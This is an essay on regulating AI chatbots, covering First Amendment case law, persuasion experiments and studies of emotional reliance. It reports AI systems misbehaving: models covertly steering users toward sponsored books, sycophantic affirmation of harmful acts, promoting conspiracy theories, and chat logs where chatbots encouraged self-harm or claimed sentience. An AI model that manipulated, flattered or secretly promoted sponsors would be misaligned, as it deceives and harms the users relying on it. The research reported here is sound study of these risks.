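Judges have disagreed about where to draw this line for social media. Arkansas banned designs and algorithms that could "cause" a user to commit suicide, develop an eating disorder or become addicted. According to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*, Judge Timothy Brooks blocked the law because it restricted speech based on its content. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that he also found it covered too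 much protected speech.

In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a law that stops platforms from showing children personalised feeds without their parents' consent. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge called such a feed a "mirror" of the user's own interests and did not consider it speech. Meta, Google and TikTok asked again later that month and lost again, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

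The Arkansas law depended on what the content might do to people, whereas California's law covers how posts reach children, whatever the posts say. A limit on unprompted messages at night would therefore be easier to defend than New York's ban on flattering minors. The mirror comparison would not help New York much, because a feed shows a child existing posts while a chatbot writes new sentences.

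### Balkin's way around the First Amendment

American courts can treat a limit on using or selling information as a limit on speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), for instance, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacists' prescription records and their use in marketing drugs. Balkin devised the idea of information fiduciaries partly to solve this problem. In his 2014 blog post, he looked for a way to protect digital privacy that courts would not strike down on the same grounds.

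Balkin (2015) argues that the state may limit what digital companies do with their users' data on the same basis that it holds doctors to a duty of confidentiality. A state can enforce that duty without suppressing an idea it dislikes.

Some scholars doubt that this helps much. Bambauer (2016), in *The Relationships between Speech and Conduct*, thinks Balkin's focus on relationships explains a good deal of free-speech law, including some outside fiduciary relationships, but finds its implications for internet services "somewhat limited." Feld, writing for the LPE Project, sees no clear First Amendment advantage in fiduciary duties over an ordinary privacy statute. Chatbots may strengthen Balkin's argument, since someone who has spent months discussing her debts with an assistant has a closer relationship with its provider than most people had with a website in 2016.

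### *Chiles v. Salazar* and talk therapy

A recent case about human therapists complicates Balkin's argument. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state law that barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. She only talked with her clients, using no drugs or physical techniques. Eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with her in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026.

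Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the state could not turn Chiles's speech into conduct by calling it treatment, and that licensed professionals have much the same free-speech rights as everyone else. The law let her affirm a client's identity but not help the client try to change it, so it discriminated by viewpoint, which a government can almost never justify. Gorsuch recalled that American psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Colorado's theory, a state could probably have punished counsellors then for affirming gay clients.

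The ruling leaves several kinds of law standing:

- States can still punish fraud.
- They can generally require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech.
- They can regulate conduct even if doing so incidentally affects speech. Gorsuch's example is a ban on outdoor fires, which also stops a protester from burning a flag.
- Patients can still sue for malpractice. They must prove that a breach of duty injured them, which leaves "breathing room" for protected speech.

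Justice Elena Kagan added that a law that took no side would raise "a different and more difficult question". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that states may regulate medical treatment even when it consists of words.

Commentators on both sides have read too much into *Chiles*. Under the opinion, rules requiring doctors to inform patients do not usually trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, but a Daily Journal commentary claims that they must now pass it. NetChoice calls the case a "direct warning" to states whose AI bills prohibit certain outputs or require disclosures. The warning is fair for many of the prohibitions, but not for factual disclosures about a sale. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* more cautiously predicts a series of challenges to limits on what professionals may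 say.

After *Chiles*, Balkin's argument cannot rest on a general rule that professionals' speech has less protection. It is now strongest for duties to keep secrets and avoid conflicts of interest. A law that stops a provider from selling users' confidences or taking commissions is neutral about whether borrowing is wise, but a law that requires the assistant to argue against debt is not.

The ruling also favours negligence suits over bans. A family suing for negligence must prove breach and injury, as a malpractice claimant does, whereas New York can fine a company whose chatbot flatters a child even if the child was not harmed. The company could even argue that the ban is viewpoint discrimination, because it forbids a chatbot to overpraise an essay but not to criticise it harshly. New York would answer that insincere praise is not a viewpoint and that the law protects minors. But in 2011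 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, even though that law was also meant to protect them.

### The cases still to come

No court appears to have ruled on a companion-chatbot law as of early December 2026, but companies could challenge much in the new laws. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) warns that broad definitions like Washington's could cover an ordinary customer-service bot that tries to build brand loyalty. Oregon's law lets users sue for damages fixed by statute, which further weakens the comparison with malpractice.

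NetChoice, which won the Arkansas case, filed two related suits in November. One challenges a Vermont law that takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes a duty of care based on how websites' design and use of data affect minors (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). A ruling could show whether a statutory duty of care can survive where a list of forbidden harms did not.

The other suit, described in Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026), challenges warnings that New York wrote for websites to display. A federal court blocked a similar Colorado law in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). These warnings are harder to defend than a notice of who is paying whom, because the effect of social media on health is disputed.

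AI companies do not always win such challenges. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on technology that makes "nudified" images of people.

### Influence that a user cannot notice

FIRE argues that the remedy for misleading speech is more speech. It cites Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners and led many to demand government action. Newspapers could explain the next morning that the play was fiction because everyone had heard the same broadcast. But nobody can correct a slight bias towards one lender in thousands of private conversations if nobody knows about it. The woman in the loan case chose to consult an assistant, but she did not agree to have it promote a particular lender.

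Defenders of free speech can reply that nearly all persuasion works partly unnoticed. Listeners don't monitor the rhythm of a good speech, and a law against every unnoticed influence would cover most rhetoric. Under a narrower test, the law would apply only if the company hid a fact that would have changed how much weight the user gave the advice, such as the referral fee.

The curiosity hook that De Freitas and colleagues tested works in plain view. Still, people who argue from respect for adults' choices should have some concern about a design that delays users who have said they want to leave, though a minute and a half is a short delay to legislate about.

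### Users who want the product as it is

Techdirt describes a case that is difficult for critics of chatbots to answer. A man whose wife was mentally ill had gone a long time without affection when he began talking to a companion chatbot. He knew it was "just code running on a server", but its words still moved him. A regulator who made the chatbot colder for the man's own good would overrule a choice he understood better than the regulator did.

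His choice does not cover everything the provider might do, however. He agreed to affectionate conversation, but he may not know who reads what he says about his wife or whether the chatbot becomes more affectionate when his subscription is about to lapse. A legislature could regulate those practices without restricting affectionate conversation.

It could also require providers to let adults turn flattery on or off. That would respect the man's choice and help users who never wanted it. But a company can offer a reliable switch only if it can control how much its model flatters, and OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests this is difficult.

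### What fraud and disclosure law would do about the loan

If the provider advertised its assistant as impartial, the woman would have a good argument that it had deceived her, and the First Amendment would not protect the lie. Silence is harder to punish. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), fundraisers kept 85 cents of every dollar they raised while telling donors that a significant part went to charity. The Supreme Court let Illinois sue them for fraud, but it said that merely failing to volunteer a fundraiser's fee is not fraud. A provider that said nothing about its $200 might avoid liability for fraud on the same reasoning.

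A disclosure rule would close this gap. "We receive $200 if you take this loan" is a factual statement and should not be controversial. The provider might object that a personal answer about debt is not commercial speech, but the lender's payment makes that objection weak.

Securities law has long required something similar. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), an investment adviser had bought shares, recommended them to clients and sold its own holding when the price rose. The Supreme Court held that regulators could make the adviser disclose this practice without proving that it had meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money. A secret fee for recommending a loan raises the same problem, even if the loan is the best on the market.

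Legislators could probably also ban the fee outright, because the rule, like Gorsuch's ban on fires, would apply whatever the assistant said. Since 1974, Congress has banned kickbacks for referring home buyers to mortgage-related services. The provider could cite *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on paying federal employees for speeches and articles because it discouraged them from speaking. But that case did not involve secret payments from a company for recommending it to someone in debt.

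Under the free-speech view, a legislature could not decide what the assistant should say about borrowing. Once the woman knew about the fee, she could take an expensive loan on the assistant's recommendation. The provider could also retain its daily-use target and the friendly manner that keeps her talking past midnight.

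## How far conversational AI changes what people believe and buy

A rule that made the provider disclose its $200 fee would protect the woman in the loan case only if knowing about the fee changed how she responded to the advice. People who defend adults' freedom to choose generally expect that it would. Lange and Marks think users who rely on an assistant are badly placed to resist it. The danger would be small if people were hard to persuade, and according to Scientific American, the prevailing view has been that it is extremely hard to change anyone's mind about politics. Researchers have now tested these assumptions in randomised experiments on more than 100,000 people.

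### Political opinions

In the largest set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical set-up raised average agreement by 9.4 points, for example from 50 to 59.4. This figure is not the percentage of people who changed sides.

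A model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of their effect on opinion remained.

Voters choosing between famous candidates moved much less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that three rounds of messages moved support for the candidate by two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of that shift remained after a month. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

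Stated vote choice is a closer match to that benchmark. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were about three percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. Lin and colleagues found larger differences, of roughly six to ten points, in Canada and Poland. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, support shifted by at least ten points. Americans had presumably already heard much more about Harris and Trump than about the ballot measure, and most people know even less about the difference between two lenders.

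Whether the conversation itself makes a model more persuasive is less certain. In the British experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments had far more participants, so their result deserves more weight.

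### Models against paid persuaders

These effects would matter less if any competent salesman could match them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared human persuaders with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants took a quiz of two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. A human or the model tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

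Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was widest when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, at 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. Claude still failed to mislead quiz takers more than half the time, even though they had only their chat partner to rely on.

Comparing an AI's persuasiveness with that of online survey participants is not a very demanding test, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier comparisons with humans gave conflicting results, largely depending on context. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited much stronger opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and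 competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and professional canvassers by 6.9, while the models moved it by about 14 in the experiments with debaters. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

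Another of these experiments used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or an AI. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

But the effects faded. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

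### Which levers matter

The 2025 British experiments also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Extra opinion change, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to provide information, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
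| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between the two GPT-4o versions to post-training, the stage that includes preference training. The reward model in the second row works like those developers use to make answers more likeable, except that it predicts which reply will change the user's mind. With this reward model, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

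The most persuasive settings worked mostly by adding factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The 2026 contest with debaters is consistent with this. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. But participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so they had little basis for trusting an inaccurate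 model less.

Personal information made the models in these experiments only slightly more persuasive, which is somewhat reassuring about memory features. But the models were given only a person's opinion, age, politics and similar details. None had the kind of information an assistant can gather over eight months of conversation, such as when a user sleeps badly and what she is ashamed of.

### What a ban on emotional tactics would miss

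Washington and New York have written laws against flattery, emotional appeals and feigned loneliness in chatbots that talk to minors. If the aim is to stop chatbots from changing people's opinions, such laws miss the most effective tactic, which is to pile up facts. In the Canadian election experiment, the share of people saying they would vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot that favoured him. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to avoid facts, the increase was only 2.5 points. (They saw no clear difference of this kind for his rival Mark Carney, or in vote choice in Poland.)

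Getting people to act may be different from changing their beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. They counted only people who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and signed. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, the persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

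In the second experiment, the researchers tried eight strategies, including stirring emotions, asking for a series of growing commitments and helping people plan when they would act. Providing information about the issue worked least well, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies worked best, raising it by 23.7. The researchers also found no sign that the set-ups that changed the most opinions produced the most signatures.

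Banning emotional tactics would do little to limit persuasion, even though they change what people do. All eight strategies worked, and the gap between the best and the worst was small compared with the effect of either, so a company that had to give up emotional appeals could switch to another strategy and lose little. Such bans may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as preventing children from becoming attached to a chatbot. To limit persuasion itself, a rule would have to address what the company has told or trained the model to achieve, which is roughly what duties of loyalty and bans on referral fees try to do.

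In the petition experiments, the conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but changed behaviour mostly among people who did. Someone who asks at midnight whether to take out a loan is probably already inclined to take one, which makes them more like the existing supporters.

### When persuasion helps

The same ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence point by point, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% among those who discussed it with the AI, and was still lower two months later.

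In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the article's authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. The corrected record that Costello and colleagues released in September covers 2,044 believers and still shows a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two separate experiments, which is better evidence than a reanalysis of the same data.

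Later experiments extended the result to harder cases. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found in *Dialogues on Democracy* that AI conversations reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans, and that belief fell most among the firmest believers. Appealing to participants' values worked no better than addressing their evidence. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots can also weaken belief in new conspiracy theories while they are still spreading.

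A model can also talk people into believing a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell when it argued against it. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards, so a provider that relied on users' ratings would have preferred the version that misled them.

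Later corrections reversed the damage, and telling the model to say only accurate things made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A duty of accuracy would therefore do some good, especially where the conclusion is false and few true facts support it. It would help less with the loan, because an assistant can say only true things about a loan at 12% and never mention the one at 11%. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers on political persuasion, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

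### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the loan case. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five current models.

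| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

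The detection score is the share of books participants named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so random choice would have produced 20% in the first column.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, in a chat or on a search page, but what the model said about them had a large effect. This gives some support to OpenAI's policy of keeping advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers, although a list of books differs from an advertisement under an answer. It also suggests that regulators should worry most about sponsors influencing the answer itself.

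The models rarely told outright lies about the books. They praised sponsored books, but Salvi and colleagues found that participants were most likely to pick one when the model added caveats to the alternatives or described them perfunctorily. Participants also chose sponsored books more often when the model tailored its pitch to them, which qualifies the finding that personal details hardly matter in politics. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these associations may not be causal.

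Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Those the model had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of real conviction. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and roughly two thirds of participants took the dollar however they had shopped. Most of them evidently didn't care much which book they got, and such choices are easier to redirect. People may resist more when choosing a loan. On the other hand, the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser could match its products to the people most likely to want them.

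### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

All twelve state laws on companion chatbots require telling people that they are talking to an AI, but this seems to do little to weaken persuasion. The voters in the American election experiment knew that an AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which debunking worked equally well whether people thought the chatbot was a machine or a person. Such notices can still protect people in other ways, for instance by stopping them from setting out to visit a chatbot they believe is a real woman.

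A friendly manner may matter more than the chatbot's identity. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more readily when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong. Tools for checking its claims restored some of their scepticism.

Disclosing the sponsor is the most important remedy for the loan, and the book experiment is the best available test of it. Participants who saw the warning and the labels chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, 5.7 percentage points less than the unlabelled group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points as well as for none, so the result does not prove that labels are useless. The labelled group was also recruited about two weeks after the unlabelled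 one, which makes the comparison a little less secure.

The label was also a weak disclosure. A reader who sees "Sponsored" learns that somebody paid something, but not that the model has been instructed to talk down the other books. Participants who had seen the labels were as likely as the others to give up their book once the researchers explained the full scheme. A notice such as "we receive $200 if you take this loan, and nothing if you don't" might work better, but none of these experiments tested one like it.

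### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all the participants came from survey panels and were paid to have the conversation. Outside a study, they could have closed the window or looked up the answer. Vargiu and Nai add that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages. Shoppers can also compare prices, although many use an assistant to avoid doing so.

Most of the political experiments also measured survey answers. The petition and donation experiments are better because they measured actions, but signing a petition takes a minute, the donors gave away at most a £1 bonus, and nobody in any of these experiments took on a debt.

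The most important gap is that Lange's argument depends on reliance that builds up over months, whereas participants in these experiments talked to an unfamiliar AI, usually once. Repetition could make a large difference. Suppose one conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, 40% of any shift survives each month, and the effects add. With one conversation a month, the total shift just after each conversation would settle at about 17 points (10/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7). With one a week, it would settle at about 49 points, which is hard to believe. Further conversations must stop adding to the shift at some point, but the existing experiments don't show where.

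Repeated persuasion could also make users distrust an assistant. In the quiz experiment, Claude became less persuasive from one question to the next, while the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers learned Claude was unreliable. But Claude was arguing for a wrong answer about half the time. A user would have much less chance to learn this about an assistant that gave sound advice for eight months and favoured a lender once.

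### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the effect of accumulated trust by varying when an assistant starts steering users toward a sponsor. They would need a provider's help and several hundred thousand new users who agreed that their assistant might favour a sponsor at some point in the next year. The steering would start in the first week for one group and in the seventh month for another. A third group would get impartial advice throughout. Within the first two groups, some people would see no notice, some a "Sponsored" label and some the exact fee.

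The researchers would measure what people actually bought and how much more they paid than the best alternative would have cost. They would refund the difference. They would also have to track people who stopped using the assistant, since those who stay for seven months may be more trusting to begin with.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of purchases needed in each group as

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p)/d²

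where p is the average share of people choosing the sponsored product and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To tell 22% from 25%, each group would need about 3,200 purchases. Loans are rare, so if one user in twenty took one out during the experiment, each group would need about 64,000 people. The two starting dates and three kinds of notice make six groups, and the impartial group is a seventh, so the experiment would need about 450,000 people in all. That is beyond most universities but feasible for a company with a billion users.

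If steering worked much better in the seventh month than in the first, and disclosing the exact fee barely weakened it, protecting the woman in the loan case would require a rule that removed the fee. If disclosure instead brought purchases back to the impartial group's level, it would protect her well enough, and Lange's argument from reliance would be much weaker.

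## Whether emotional reliance on chatbots harms users

A user who comes to depend on a chatbot as her main source of comfort or company could lose sleep, lose friends or lose touch with reality, and the families suing OpenAI say that some users have died as a result. The duty of care and the fiduciary duty both depend partly on whether such harm occurs, because negligence law requires a foreseeable harm and Lange's fiduciary argument assumes that users are vulnerable to a provider's decisions. Researchers have run good randomised trials on ordinary users and mostly found small effects. The evidence of grave harm comes from hospital notes, chat logs and news reports, which are much harder to interpret.

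### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much models flatter people and how that flattery affects them. They tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by a vote of the forum's readers, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

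The study's best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions more often than people did, by a margin that The Decoder reports as 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models nearly 90%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either backed them or disapproved. On seven-point scales, people whose model backed them felt about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined a dispute and read a single reply. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that a human had written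 the reply made a difference to these judgments. Participants rated the flattering replies more highly and were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

Nobody checked whether the 800 people later apologised. Even if flattery ended some of their friendships, they would have trouble suing, because courts do not normally award damages for a prolonged quarrel.

### What users would otherwise have done

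Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that these experiments compare one AI with another. In one of them, the researchers told the disapproving model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people get advice like that. Someone who has fallen out with a brother would more likely complain to a friend, who might take their side even more readily than a chatbot would. The human replies behind the 49% figure came from strangers on the internet and advice columnists rather than friends. Tappin, who worked on the British experiments on political persuasion, accepts that the study measures the effect of more flattery against less, but whether chatbots harm people also depends on what they replace.

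Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Cheng and Lee also worked on *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which addresses part of the objection, though it is not a reply to Tappin. In that study, 1,364 Americans spent three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters.

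By the end of the study, users of the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI. They did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no different. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller.

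This design removes the AI that condemns its users, but it still does not compare a chatbot with a friend. The group without an AI completed only the first and last surveys, so it provides no comparison for the weekly questions about social life.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions briefly, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. This gives some support to the fiduciary argument, because people can't protect themselves by choosing what they like if they prefer the version that leaves them slightly less content with their friends.

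Tappin's objection applies equally to evidence that chatbots help users. A therapy chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a four-week trial, but the comparison group was on a waiting list, which may itself make people feel worse. De Freitas and colleagues used better comparisons in their experiments, which found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. Tappin describes one in which 15 minutes with a chatbot helped about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not help.

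People may benefit more from regular human company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A companion chatbot may therefore help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, but leave a user worse off if it replaces a call to a friend.

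### Four weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

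The assigned conditions made little difference. At the end, people who used either voice were less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. These estimates need some care because they hold daily use constant, even though the assignment itself changed how long people talked.

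More alarmingly, participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels of each. But participants chose how long to talk. For example, someone whose partner left in the second week might well have felt lonelier and talked to the chatbot more because of the breakup.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole group. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and the season could explain either change. The average participant talked to the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

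*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial, in which researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make it act more or less eager for a relationship with the user. The most eager versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences. Each of the 2,028 adults in the trial talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

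Users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. In the first session, they found the chatbot 11 points more engaging than other participants found the cold versions, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. After a month, their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who used a cold version.

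Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependency. A relationship-seeking chatbot produced one extra case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional subjects. These figures come from questionnaires, not clinical diagnoses, but they weaken the defence that a warm chatbot simply gives people what they want. Providers often train models on ratings of single conversations, and users find a chatbot most appealing in their first conversation with it.

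### Two weeks without one

Taking chatbots away is the most direct way to test what they replace. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the main assistants in the users' browsers.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The difference remained two weeks after the experiment ended. The two-week group also met more people in person, but general well-being did not change. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it.

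For 84% of these people, the most frequent use of ChatGPT was productivity rather than company, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Some said that when they were without it, they asked relatives for recipes or talked problems over with colleagues. Without an assistant, the woman in the loan case might likewise have asked a sister about the loan.

The participants knew what they had given up, which could have influenced their answers. More of the one-day group also dropped out, 26% against 14%. If the result holds up, it describes a downside of usefulness that neither duty addresses well. A provider that gives a user a good recipe does not betray or endanger her, even if she would otherwise have called her mother.

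The best evidence on longer use of companion apps is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. This pattern could appear even if the apps did no harm, because people whose friendships are already fading have more reason to keep using them.

### Delusions in chat logs and hospital notes

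*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages shared by 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or by their families. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o rather than a companion app. The researchers defined 28 behaviours, used another AI model to search the messages for them, and checked a sample by hand.

The chatbots flattered users in more than 70% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21%. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on more than twice as long as it otherwise did. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of these, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after 10%. When users described violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence only 17% of the time.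 One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

These logs show that the behaviour occurred, which makes it hard for a provider to call it unforeseeable. They can't show how common it is, because everyone in the sample had reported harm. They also can't show that romance prolonged the conversations, because a user in love would probably write more anyway. Moore and colleagues still recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express love or claim to be conscious. An exception for fiction might not be safe, because one participant began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a living version of one of the characters.

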